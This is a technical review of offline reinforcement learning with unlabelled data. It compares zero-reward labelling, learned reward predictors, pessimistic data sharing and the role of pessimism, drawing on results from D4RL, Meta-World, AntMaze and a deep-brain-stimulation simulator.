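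With a linear model, the regression that PDS uses has exactly one solution, so ten linear models fitted to the same data would be identical and $\sigma$ would be 0 everywhere. Neural networks trained on the same data differ because their training is partly random, but Hu and colleagues don't prove that these differences match the size of the errors. The feature formula in the theorem avoids this difficulty but assumes that the features determine the reward. If the features omit whether the drawer has moved, the formula can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

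The models can also disagree too much. If their mean prediction is right but their individual predictions vary widely, PDS gives a good step a reward of 0. But the transition stays in the training set and still records what follows the action.

The arm's owners could detect both faults in their audited recordings by counting the penalised labels that exceed the true reward and the successes labelled 0.

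### Rewards that are not linear

Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend PDS beyond linear rewards. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. With $z$ standing for a pair, the kernel in their experiments is

$$\kappa(z,z')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\Big)$$

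It equals 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length $l$. The reward model predicts high rewards near labelled steps that earned high rewards. The uncertainty grows with distance from all labelled steps. The label is again the prediction minus a multiple of the uncertainty, with negative values set to 0.

Suppose the labelled data contain 99 copies of one step, each with a reward of 1, the penalty strength is 0.5 and the regularisation constant is 1. An unlabelled copy of the same step gets a label of 0.94. A step at distance $l$ has a prediction of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.40, so its label is 0.20. At distance $2l$ the penalty exceeds the prediction, so the label is 0.

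The bound has the same two parts as before. For a kernel with $d$ features and episodes of $H$ steps, the loss is at most of the order

$$H\sqrt{d/N_0}+H^{5/2}\sqrt{d/N_1}$$

where $N_0$ and $N_1$ now count whole recordings. Lai and colleagues split the pooled data into $H$ parts, one for each step of the episode. This saves a factor of $\sqrt d$ in the part for transitions and costs a factor of $\sqrt H$.

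They derive these rates by assuming that the data cover every direction of the feature space. They show that this is impossible for a kernel with infinitely many features, such as the one in their experiments, so they test the rates numerically. In a small artificial problem with eight-step episodes, the value of the learned policy closely followed the predicted curve $c_0-c_1/\sqrt{N_0}-c_2/\sqrt{N_1}$. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, the kernel generally beat linear, quadratic and cubic features with at most 500 unlabelled recordings. Neither experiment compares the penalised labels with zero-reward labels.

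### How many labels the penalised model needs

Only labels reduce the reward part of the bound, so the practical value of PDS depends on how many labels it needs. Zhang and colleagues tested this while comparing ways to choose which steps to label. For each method, they trained a penalised reward model as in PDS and then ran IQL. The table shows the share of states that needed labels for the policy to reach 95% of the return achieved with all rewards known.

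| D4RL dataset | Transitions | Labels chosen by their method | Labels chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze (Maze2d) | 2 million | 0.20% | 2.25% |
| Large maze (Maze2d) | 4 million | 0.15% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 200,000 | 0.71% | 7.06% |

Even random labelling got close to full performance with a small share of the rewards. But 0.15% of the large maze dataset is still about 6,000 labels, and 7.06% of HalfCheetah is about 14,000, if nearly all states in each dataset are distinct. In an artificial 48-state problem that satisfied the linear assumptions exactly, reaching the 95% level took only 12 chosen labels out of a possible 4,096, compared with 132 random ones.

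The saving from choosing labels carefully persisted when Zhang and colleagues replaced IQL with CQL. None of these experiments included runs with zero labels.

### Pessimism about rewards alone

PDS is pessimistic in both its reward labels and the offline algorithm that trains on them. Zhu and colleagues keep only the pessimistic labels. They argue that with enough varied unlabelled data, the algorithm can accurately estimate what follows each action and needs no further pessimism. They label the data with a pessimistic reward, then run fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly fits Q-values to their targets without penalising unfamiliar actions. A second version learns a model of the environment and trains the policy in it.

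The condition for this is called "semi-coverage". The labelled data must cover the steps of the best policy, and the pooled data must cover the steps of every possible policy. Random exploration can provide the coverage needed in the pooled data, but expert recordings alone usually can't.

The reward model also uses the unlabelled data to reduce its uncertainty. The method first trains a random forest, a flexible predictor made of many decision trees, on the labelled data to predict rewards. It then fits a simpler regression to the forest's errors on the same data, and another regression to the forest's predictions on the unlabelled data. It adds the two regressions' predictions to estimate the reward, then subtracts a multiple of the estimate's standard error.

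This is consistent with the result that unlabelled data can't reduce reward uncertainty in a linear problem, because the gain arises when the forest captures something about the reward that the simple regression misses. The correction also relies on the simple regression that best fits the forest's predictions being the same in both datasets, which may not hold if an expert recorded one dataset and a beginner recorded the other.

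The motivating application is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which an implant sends electrical pulses to the brain. The policy chooses between a high and a low current. The device records brain signals every second, but the reward comes from a score for slowness of movement that arrives only every two minutes. Zhu and colleagues built a simulator from one patient's data and used it to generate 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations. The table gives the total reward averaged over 200 repetitions; values closer to zero are better.

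| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Minimum-reward (zero) labelling | −1205 |
| No sharing | −1198 |
| No sharing, with pessimistic rewards | −1179 |
| Plain reward prediction | −1166 |
| PDS | −1142 |
| Pessimism about rewards only | −1124 |

The standard errors are at most 2.3, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test is hard for zero labelling, because labelled observations make up less than 1% of the pool. If training follows those proportions, zero labelling shrinks the difference in reward between the two currents to under 1% of its true size. The winning method may also have benefited from using a random forest, the same kind of model that generates the simulator's rewards. And the simulated data come from random choices of current, which suits a method that needs broad coverage.

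A further test, which did not include PDS, used expert labelled data on halfcheetah, walker2d and hopper. Applying pessimism only to the rewards scored highest in most cases, and well above zero labelling.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that penalises uncertainty about transitions as well as rewards. It did better than pessimism about rewards alone when the unlabelled data came from a nearly optimal policy, but worse when the data were close to random exploration. Data from a good policy contain few alternative actions, so the algorithm has little evidence about what would happen if it took them.

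## Does the advantage of zero labels survive a change of algorithm and dataset?

The advantage of zero labels mostly disappears. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with IQL in place of CQL, and plain reward prediction scored higher than zero labelling in 14 of their 18 tests, with three wins for zero labelling and one tie. The two studies differ in much more than the algorithm, so it is hard to tell what caused the reversal. In some of the new tests, policies trained with the true rewards also scored far below those trained with predicted ones, which suggests that something besides the labels affected the results.

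All the scores below are means over five training runs. The tests include PDS, which lowers each predicted reward according to its uncertainty.

### Meta-World with IQL

Hu and colleagues used the same four door and drawer tasks as the earlier study, with the same amounts of data for each.

| Task | No sharing | Zero labelling | Reward predictor | PDS | Oracle labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
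| Open the door | 4.8 | 16.2 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 20.6 |
| Close the door | 0.0 | 0.0 | 110.8 | 114.3 | 113.2 |
| Open the drawer | 29.6 | 30.4 | 102.6 | 153.8 | 135.6 |
| Close the drawer | 175.0 | 182.2 | 182.2 | 182.8 | 182.6 |
| Average | 52.4 | 57.2 | 105.5 | 119.1 | 113.0 |

These scores are returns, while Yu and colleagues reported success rates. An episode lasts 200 steps and continues after a success, so a return of 182 presumably means the drawer stayed closed for all but about 18 steps. A policy that opens the door at step 180 of every attempt would have a success rate of 100% but a return of about 20. The low returns for door opening may therefore come from slow policies as well as failed attempts.

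With IQL, the predictor gained 53 points over no sharing and zero labelling gained 5. With CQL, the predictor had gained 8 percentage points and zero labelling 23.

More than half of the predictor's lead over zero labelling comes from door closing, where it also led with CQL, by 99.3% to 12.3%. The ranking reversed on the opening tasks. With CQL, the predictor never opened the door and opened the drawer in only 13.3% of attempts, compared with 51.9% and 61.8% for zero labelling. With IQL, the predictor led on both tasks, though its lead on door opening is well within the ranges (±12.9 for the predictor and ±12.1 for zero labelling).

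Zero labelling scored 30.4 ± 60.4 on drawer opening. If the ± figure is a standard deviation over the five runs, it is twice the mean, which suggests that one run scored about 150, roughly as well as PDS, and the other four scored almost nothing. The score for no sharing, 29.6 ± 58.7, fits the same pattern. Zero labelling seems to have been unreliable on this task, and a few more successful runs would have raised its average considerably.

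Hu and colleagues suggest that zero labelling did poorly because the shared data were high-quality, so the zeros caused a large reward bias. This explanation fits door closing, where Yu and colleagues had found a 99.2% success rate in the shared data, but not drawer opening, where they had found only 0.1%. Zero labels should be almost identical to true labels on drawer opening, yet zero labels scored 30.4 and true labels scored 135.6. Either the recordings in the two studies differ more than described, or unstable training caused most of the gap.

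### Three goals in a medium maze

The AntMaze tests used one medium-sized maze with three possible goals, each treated as a separate task. Hu and colleagues assigned each recording to a task either at random (the "undirected" version) or according to which goal was closest to the ant's final position (the "directed" version). For each task, its own recordings kept their true rewards, and the recordings from the other two tasks were the unlabelled data.

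They did this for two D4RL datasets. The "play" data contain trips between hand-picked places in the maze, and the "diverse" data contain trips between random ones.

| Recordings | Zero labelling | Reward predictor | CDS+UDS | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play, directed | 15.8 | 26.2 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| Play, undirected | 19.6 | 27.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Diverse, directed | 8.7 | 20.2 | 33.3 | 53.2 |
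| Diverse, undirected | 9.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 | 42.5 |

The predictor scored 8 to 33 points higher than zero labelling in all four tests. In the three-goal maze tests with CQL, zero labelling had reached the goal in 26.5% of attempts and the predictor in 3.8%. Those CQL tests also divided the recordings at random, so the undirected rows are the closest match. In these rows, zero labelling scored 7 to 17 points lower than it had with CQL, while the predictor scored 23 to 38 points higher. The reversal in the maze therefore comes more from learned rewards doing better than from zeros doing worse.

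Comparing the two divisions also suggests that the false zeros mattered little. A random division leaves about two thirds of all arrivals at a given goal in the unlabelled data, where zero labelling wrongly gives them zero reward. The directed division puts most recordings that end near the goal into the labelled data, so it should produce far fewer false zeros. Yet zero labelling scored about the same under both divisions, and slightly lower under the directed one. However, the directed division also makes the labelled and unlabelled data less alike, which could have cancelled the benefit of fewer false zeros.

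The random division is a case in which Yu and colleagues expect zero labels to do no harm, because the labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution. Hu and colleagues' maze results can't confirm or refute this, because they include no scores for training on the labelled data alone (no sharing). Hu and colleagues describe PDS as comparable to oracle labelling, but their maze results include no oracle scores either.

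Zero labels did much better with the weighting from conservative data sharing. This combination, CDS+UDS, averaged 38.0 over the four tests, compared with 29.0 for the predictor, 13.5 for plain zero labelling and 41.2 for PDS. So the predictor's advantage in the maze is only over unweighted zeros. The comparison isn't quite even, because the predictor had no weighting. How the weighting worked here is also unclear, since it relies on conservative Q-values, which CQL learns but IQL does not. Hu and colleagues state that they combined plain zero labelling with IQL but don't explain what they did for CDS+UDS.

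### Hopper and walker2d

Each locomotion test had 50,000 labelled transitions and between 100,000 and 600,000 unlabelled ones. Scores are on the *D4RL* scale.

| Body | Labelled and unlabelled data | Unlabelled transitions | Zero labelling | Reward predictor | PDS | Oracle labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium and medium | 100,000 | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | Medium and medium | 400,000 | 57.3 | 68.9 | 77.8 | 67.4 |
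| Hopper | Medium and medium | 600,000 | 56.6 | 68.5 | 75.9 | 68.2 |
| Hopper | Expert and random | 100,000 | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random and expert | 100,000 | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | Medium and medium | 100,000 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker2d | Medium and medium | 400,000 | 75.3 | 70.9 | 80.1 | 77.7 |
| Walker2d | Medium and medium | 600,000 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
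| Walker2d | Expert and random | 100,000 | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | Random and expert | 100,000 | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

When both datasets were medium, the choice of label made a moderate difference. The predictor scored 6 to 12 points higher than zero labels on hopper, while on walker2d each method was ahead in some cases. Compared with true rewards, zeros lowered the score by 8 to 12 points on hopper and by 2 to 4 on walker2d. Increasing the unlabelled data sixfold lowered the zero-label score on hopper by only 2 points, even though the labelled share fell from a third to about 8%.

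The large differences occurred when the labelled and unlabelled data differed in quality. Zero labelling won by 25 points on hopper and 23 on walker2d when the labelled data came from an expert and the unlabelled data were random. It lost by 80 and 95 points when the labelled data were random and the unlabelled data came from an expert, and its scores were then close to those of an untrained policy.

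Zero labelling's win with expert and random data on hopper agrees with the CQL result, where it scored 78.6 and the predictor 67.6. In the IQL results, zeros worked better for poor unlabelled data and predictions for good unlabelled data, but the other CQL tests show that this isn't a general rule. When the labelled data were random and the unlabelled data were medium, and so clearly better, zero labelling still beat the predictor by 12 to 18 points. It also averaged 796.7 on the three walker tasks in the CQL study, against 506.7 for the predictor.

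### Does the outcome depend on tuning the predictor?

A stronger or weaker reward predictor could in principle change which labels perform better in any of these tests. Hu and colleagues varied the size, training time and number of reward networks, and their ablation shows where it would.

The two results in which zero labelling loses with random labelled data are reliable, because even the worst variant of the predictor scored 42.4 on hopper and 91.2 on walker2d, compared with 4.3 and 0.4 for zero labelling. Zero labelling's win on hopper with expert labels is also fairly reliable, since it scored 53.3 and the best variant of the predictor reached only 39.4.

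Zero labelling's win on walker2d depends on when the reward predictor's training stopped. Zero labelling scored 25.7, while the predictor scored 2.9 after one pass through the labelled data and 39.6 after two.

No single training time was best for every pair of datasets. On hopper with random labels, the predictor's score rose from 42.4 after one pass to 57.8 after two and 84.8 after three. With expert labels, it fell from 35.9 to 31.0 and then 27.8. Hu and colleagues found that three passes were enough to make the prediction error small and that further training led to overfitting. But a small error on the labelled data doesn't show when to stop training to get the best policy.

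### When true rewards score below predicted ones

On walker2d with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, policies trained with predicted rewards scored 95.3, and those trained with true rewards scored 15.8. On hopper, the scores were 84.7 and 40.1. The reward predictor was trained on data from an untrained policy that kept falling over, so its predictions for the expert data were probably poor.

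The network's errors may have happened to help. If it gave expert steps rewards well above their true values, the expert recordings would look even better than they are, and the policy would follow them more closely. We can't confirm this from the scores alone. The true rewards should already favour expert steps over random ones, so they should not have left the walker barely able to move. A difference between the runs unrelated to label accuracy, such as the scale of the rewards, could also be involved.

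The opposite pairing, 50,000 expert transitions with 100,000 random ones, also gave an odd result. On hopper, IQL scored 18.1 with true rewards and 53.3 with zero labels, whereas CQL had scored 77.1 from 10,000 expert transitions alone. IQL may have been copying the random transitions regardless of their labels, but checking this would require a run on only the labelled data, which the locomotion results don't include.

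In these results, the correct labels score 80 points below the predicted ones, so the predictor's higher score than zero labels can't be evidence that its labels were closer to the truth.

The description of the tests has some smaller inconsistencies. The text mentions 50 labelled recordings, while the results table lists 50,000 labelled transitions. These figures agree for an expert hopper that keeps going for the full 1,000 steps, but an untrained hopper falls over almost at once, so 50 of its recordings would contain far fewer transitions. The text also reports success in a simulated kitchen, but the results tables contain no kitchen scores.

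Both groups of researchers had a method of their own to promote. Yu and colleagues proposed zero labelling and its weighted version, while Hu and colleagues proposed PDS. Zero labels and plain predictions were both baselines for PDS, so Hu and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour either. Still, they examined many versions of the predictor and published no similar search for zero labelling.

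### What changed between the two studies

| | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Offline algorithm | CQL | IQL |
| Labelled hopper transitions | 10,000 or 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Unlabelled hopper transitions | 1 million in most tests | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Labelled share of the hopper data | about 1% in most tests | 8% to 33% |
| Training batches | half from the labelled data | pooled data, with no balancing described |
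| Meta-World score | success rate | return |
| Reward predictor | no training details | several network sizes and training times |

No run changes only the algorithm. Some CQL tests, however, vary the number of labels and the amount of unlabelled data separately. Doubling the expert labels from 10,000 to 20,000, for example, reduced zero labelling's lead over the predictor from 12.7 points to 2.5. With 50,000 labels, the predictor might have matched or beaten zero labelling even under the same algorithm. The number of labels is therefore a plausible cause of part of the reversal, at least when the labels come from an expert.

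The closest match between the studies is the hopper test with random labelled data and 100,000 unlabelled expert transitions. Zero labelling scored 81.8 with CQL and 4.3 with IQL. The IQL run did much worse even though it had 50,000 transitions labelled with true rewards, compared with 10,000 in the CQL run.

The additional random data could have hurt the IQL run by diluting the expert behaviour, but experts still supplied two thirds of that run's data. If the CQL run used balanced batches, as the main hopper tests did, only half of its training data came from experts. In that case, dilution is an unlikely explanation, and the algorithm is the more likely cause.

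Even so, most of the 78-point drop would remain with perfect labels. The score with oracle labels fell from 96.3 with CQL to 40.1 with IQL, a drop of 56 points. Zero labels scored 14.5 points below true rewards in the CQL run and 35.8 below in the IQL run, so the false labels were more harmful in the second study.

This match also lacks the most important comparison, because the CQL study has no reward-predictor run for random labelled data with expert unlabelled data. A learned reward might have beaten 81.8 there as well. Testing both kinds of label with IQL on the 10,000 random and 100,000 expert transitions, or with CQL on the larger dataset, would separate the causes much better than the published scores do.

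### Later papers

Later researchers often cite zero labelling or use it as a component, but few test it directly against a learned reward. The table includes the two original studies for comparison.

| Work | Offline algorithm | Labelled data | Zero labels against learned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | CQL | 10,000 or 20,000 hopper transitions | zeros ahead in most tests |
| Hu and colleagues | IQL | 50,000 hopper or walker2d transitions | predictions ahead in most tests |
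| Wang, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting Offline RL with Unlabeled Data* | TD3BC and IQL | *D4RL* data with some states removed | both rated below the paper's own method |
| Zhu and colleagues | fitted Q iteration for the paper's own method | 160 observations | predictions ahead |
| *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) | Q-learning | a limited budget of states | zeros used as the fixed rule |

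Wang and colleagues removed many of the labelled transitions in a certain range of states and supplied a small unlabelled set, 1% of a medium or expert dataset. On walker2d, removing 60% of the data in such a range lowered the score of TD3BC, which adds imitation to ordinary value learning, from 93.21 to 2.68. The score for IQL fell to 14.04. These drops occurred with true rewards, so they show how much missing states alone can lower a policy's score.

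Wang and colleagues then compared their own method with zero labelling and ORIL, a learned-reward method. Both baselines did poorly, which they attribute to a need for nearly complete coverage of the task. Their method avoids the choice of label by training a "teacher" network to imitate the unlabelled actions and gradually blending the teacher's parameters into the policy. This can work when the unlabelled actions are good, as in their tests, but imitating months of cup-lifting would not teach the robot arm to open a drawer. They left out PDS because its penalties keep a policy close to the labelled data, and they wanted the policy to move beyond that data.

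*Which Rewards Matter?* assumes that unlabelled states get zero reward and studies which states are worth labelling when only a few can be labelled. It also tests a more extreme rule that sets the whole Q-value of an unlabelled state to zero. Unlike a zero reward, this rule discards the value of everything that follows the state.

Zhang and colleagues study the same question but use the acquired labels to train a penalised reward model like the one in PDS. They still call zero labelling "surprisingly effective". The two papers therefore build on opposite answers to the labelling question, and neither compares them. *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph* (2024) also infers the missing rewards, then trains with critic-regularized regression, and describes zero labelling as an alternative.

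*Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) gives the most sceptical assessment, stating that zero labelling can be effective in "highly specific offline RL scenarios". The remark appears in a survey of related work, and the paper itself studies a setting with no reward labels. The original studies don't cover language-model agents, so they give no direct evidence about which labels would work better for them.

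Among the later results, plain reward prediction beat zero labels most clearly in the brain-stimulation simulator of Zhu and colleagues. But that test combined few reward labels with random recorded actions, so the data contained no good behaviour to copy.

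## How much of the result comes from the pessimism of the offline algorithm?

Pessimism could account for most of the score when the unlabelled data come from an expert, because a pessimistic algorithm without a reward signal tends to copy its data. Copying can't explain a large gain if the unlabelled data never solve the task. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on labels that were zero everywhere, random, or the reverse of the true reward, and many of these policies still did well. They used whole benchmark datasets instead of pools of labelled and unlabelled data, so their results show that pessimism can produce good policies from wrong rewards, but not how much it contributed to the scores in the tests of zero labelling.

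### CQL and IQL without any reward

Suppose every transition gets a reward of zero, including the labelled ones. The estimated return of every policy is then 0, and CQL's objective shrinks to

$$\max_\pi\;-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s)\big]$$

The penalty $D$ is smallest for a policy that copies the data, so the best policy does exactly that, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

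The penalty in CQL's training loss leads to the same result, since it can be rearranged as

$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\left[\log\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the usual loss for imitation learning, applied to a policy that picks actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$. Suppose the data for one state contain 90 pulls and 10 pushes, all labelled with zero reward, and the episode ends after either action. With $\alpha=5$, the full loss is smallest when the pull has a value of about 0.19 and the push about −1.68. The push has the lower value only because it is rarer in the data. The policy then pulls 87% of the time.

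The penalty also affects earlier decisions. Yu and colleagues describe CQL's values as ordinary Q-values under a reward that includes a penalty for taking an action more often than it appears in the data. When all labels are zero, the values consist only of these penalties, including those from future steps. If the recordings stop after a certain action, the policy has nothing to copy from then on, so it does better to choose a different action.

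IQL also copies the data when every label is zero. All its Q-values and state values are then 0, so every recorded action has an advantage of 0 and gets the same weight.

### When only the poor steps have rewards

IQL can do worse than copying the data when the labelled steps are poor and the unlabelled ones are good. Suppose a poor step is labelled with its true reward of 0.5, while an expert step in the same state has a true reward of 1 but is labelled 0, and the episode ends after either one. At $\beta=3$, IQL gives each poor step $e^{3\times0.5}\approx4.5$ times the weight of each expert step. The policy then takes the poor step 69% of the time, although it makes up a third of the data.

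The same thing could happen in hopper, where the true reward includes 1 for every step on which the body stays up. Episodes in the random dataset last about 22 steps, so this bonus alone gives their starting states a value of about 20. Expert episodes last about 970 steps, so the bonus would give their starting states a value of about 100, but the zero labels remove it. If both datasets contain similar starting states, IQL will favour the actions that soon lead to a fall. This would explain why IQL scored close to zero with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data.

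The same false ranking affects CQL, but strong pessimism keeps its policy close to the data, as in the lopsided pool. In the one-step example, CQL's best policy takes the poor step 44% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$ and 34% at $\alpha=5$. Lowering $\beta$ also keeps IQL close to the data, and at $\beta=0.3$ it takes the poor step 37% of the time. The difference between the two algorithms therefore depends on their settings as well as their design.

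This explanation of the published scores is untested, because no run in the two label studies changed only the algorithm. A direct test would repeat the IQL runs with a lower $\beta$ and record the weights given to the expert steps.

### Training on false rewards

Li and colleagues tested what happens when all the labels are false. They set every reward to zero, replaced each reward with a random number between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. They trained CQL, IQL and three other algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks, for a total of about 16,000 training runs.

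Two of the other algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, train the policy against a value function kept as low as the data allow. The third, the decision transformer, predicts the next action from recent steps and a desired return, and has no explicit pessimism.

Halfcheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is the cleanest test of whether CQL and IQL copy the data. Its episodes always last 1,000 steps, so early endings can't affect the result. The table compares both algorithms with plain imitation of the same data.

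| Halfcheetah data | Imitation | CQL, true rewards | CQL, all zeros | IQL, true rewards | IQL, all zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.9 | 30.7 | 1.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 42.2 | 57.2 | 43.2 | 50.0 | 39.3 |
| Medium-replay | 35.9 | 48.2 | 34.2 | 43.7 | 36.1 |
| Medium-expert | 67.9 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 94.8 | 56.5 |
| Expert | 92.9 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 96.8 | 92.9 |

With all-zero labels, both algorithms scored within 3 points of imitation on four of the five datasets. The exception is the medium-expert dataset, which mixes two levels of skill. The score on that dataset depends heavily on which level the policy follows.

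The true rewards raised CQL's score from 1.0 to 30.7 on the random data but made almost no difference on the expert data. A high score after training on expert data is therefore weak evidence that the reward labels were good.

Li and colleagues ran the policies in the simulator to choose the best strength of pessimism for each dataset and kind of label, which a strictly offline user can't do.

### Why some policies beat imitation

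ATAC did much better than imitation on some hopper data, even with false rewards.

| Data | Imitation | True rewards | All zeros | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

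Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct", the tendency of a pessimistic policy to stay, over the long run, in states the data covers. A hopper episode ends when the body falls. In the runs with false rewards, the researchers also deleted the final step of each fall, so the data contained no fallen hopper. A policy that falls therefore reaches states outside the data, and ATAC assigns a very low value to what might follow. The policy can avoid this by continuing to hop, which also earns a high true reward.

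The episode lengths support this explanation. On the medium data, recorded episodes averaged 457 steps and imitation reached 541. ATAC kept the hopper up for 999.7 of a possible 1,000 steps with all-zero labels, compared with 808 with true rewards.

Reversed rewards penalise every successful hop, yet the policy trained on them didn't learn to fall. The lower limit on ATAC's values helps to explain this. If no reward is below −1 and $\gamma=0.99$, collecting −1 forever has a value of −100, but the values can go down to −200. ATAC can therefore assign a lower value to leaving the data than to receiving the worst reward forever.

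The effect weakens when there are many ways to stay within the data. On the varied hopper medium-replay data, agents trained with any of the three false labellings scored well below those trained with the true rewards. On halfcheetah, where no episode ends early, ATAC with false rewards scored below plain imitation on the medium-expert data.

### A control for the missing falls

CQL often collapsed on hopper and walker2d with false labels, but this result is harder to interpret because the falls had also been deleted. Li and colleagues therefore also trained the algorithms on true rewards with the falls deleted.

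| Data | CQL, true rewards | CQL, true rewards, falls deleted | CQL, all zeros, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 101.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.2 |

Deleting the falls caused the collapse, and it hardly mattered whether the remaining labels were true or zero. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates became less stable without any final states. The deletion also affected IQL. On the expert hopper data, its score fell from 110.3 to 24.3 with true rewards, and it scored 66.7 with zeros.

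These runs therefore can't show how CQL handles zero labels when the falls remain in the data. A policy can then also fall without leaving the data, so the benefit that ATAC got from pessimism may not carry over.

### When the theory guarantees a good policy

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem with a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\;\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0$$

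Here $\tilde J$ is the return computed from the labels, whether or not they are correct, and $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the data don't contain the state-action pair and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises $\tilde J$ but must stay within the data.

The guarantee has two main conditions on the data. They must include every step that the best policy takes, though they need not cover anything else. They must also have a "positive bias", which means that any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible under the false labels also does well under the true reward. If such policies lose at most $\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy, the learned policy satisfies

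$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon+O(\iota)$$

where $\iota$ becomes small with enough data and strong enough pessimism. The proof also needs bounded rewards and some technical conditions.

The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the theorem is most useful when there is an independent reason to expect a positive bias. One such reason is that the data come only from the best policy, so staying within the data means acting optimally. Another is that someone stopped bad attempts early, so the longer recordings are also the better ones.

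Li and colleagues illustrate the second case with a small grid containing a key and some lava. A recording ends as soon as the agent touches the lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three kinds of false reward, but plain imitation failed to reach it.

Broader data can make the second condition harder to meet. If the owners of the robot arm add months of cup-lifting to their drawer recordings, the policy can stay within the data by lifting cups, so it needs informative rewards to choose the drawer. Li and colleagues also warn that if a dataset is biased against the user's goal, even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

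Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms are pessimistic enough, but their proofs don't directly cover CQL and IQL, the algorithms used in the comparison of zero and learned labels.

### Which zero-labelling results could be imitation?

The hopper results with random labelled data and a million unlabelled transitions are the most doubtful. Zero labelling with CQL scored 95.9 with expert unlabelled data and 47.1 with medium unlabelled data. Li and colleagues found that plain imitation of expert and medium hopper data scored 110.6 and 53.3, respectively. The two studies may have prepared their data differently, but copying the unlabelled data could have produced scores as high as those from zero labelling. True rewards raised the score with medium data to 69.8, so rewards could still improve the policy there.

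In the single-task medium maze, by contrast, the unlabelled recordings show movement through the maze but don't solve the target task, so copying them alone wouldn't direct a policy to the right goal. Adding them with zero-reward labels still raised the success rate from 17.2% to 82.7%. The few true rewards must have contributed substantially to this result, unless the actions in the labelled demonstrations were enough to guide the policy.

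The reward predictor's complete failure on the same transitions is further evidence against pure imitation. Imitation ignores rewards, so a policy that only copied the pool would have scored the same with either set of labels, which means CQL's result must have depended on the labels.

This still doesn't prove that the true rewards were necessary. An episode ends when the ant reaches the goal, which can make the goal a safe place for a pessimistic policy to go. Li and colleagues use this idea to explain why false rewards can work in Meta-World, where they ended each episode on success. With all-zero labels in their drawer-opening task, CQL succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 78% with true rewards, and IQL succeeded in 84%, compared with 93%. Only a run with zero labels everywhere could rule out a similar effect in the maze.

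The same effect is less likely in the Meta-World tests of zero and learned labels, because those episodes continued after a success. Rewards can matter even when an episode ends on success. In Li and colleagues' door-opening task, CQL's success rate fell from 82% with true rewards to 7% with zeros.

### Controls that separate rewards from imitation

Four extra runs on the same pool of data would show what the policy learns from.

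| Run | Information available to the policy |
|---|---|
| Imitate the pooled data | which actions the data contain |
| Label every step zero | the actions, and where they lead |
| Shuffle the true rewards among the labelled steps | the same, and which steps are labelled |
| Shuffle all rewards across the whole pool | the actions, where they lead, and random rewards |

If zero labelling scores no higher than the first two runs, the true rewards have added nothing measurable. If it scores much higher, the true rewards probably matter.

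Shuffling rewards only within the labelled data preserves the difference in average reward between labelled and unlabelled steps. If the labelled steps come from an expert and have an average reward of 0.8, while the unlabelled steps have zeros, the policy still learns to prefer the expert. Shuffling across the whole pool removes this difference too. All the runs should draw their training batches the same way, because balancing the batches changes which behaviour the policy copies.

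Li and colleagues ran the first two controls on complete datasets. Their random rewards resemble the last control, but shuffling the rewards would keep the original values. They credit Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) with an earlier observation that zero and random rewards can work on the D4RL running tasks. Konyushkova and colleagues compared their policies with imitation of the successful episodes, not of the whole pool.

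The main comparisons by Yu and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues used true rewards, learned rewards and no data sharing as baselines. None of these baselines isolates the effect of imitating the unlabelled data.

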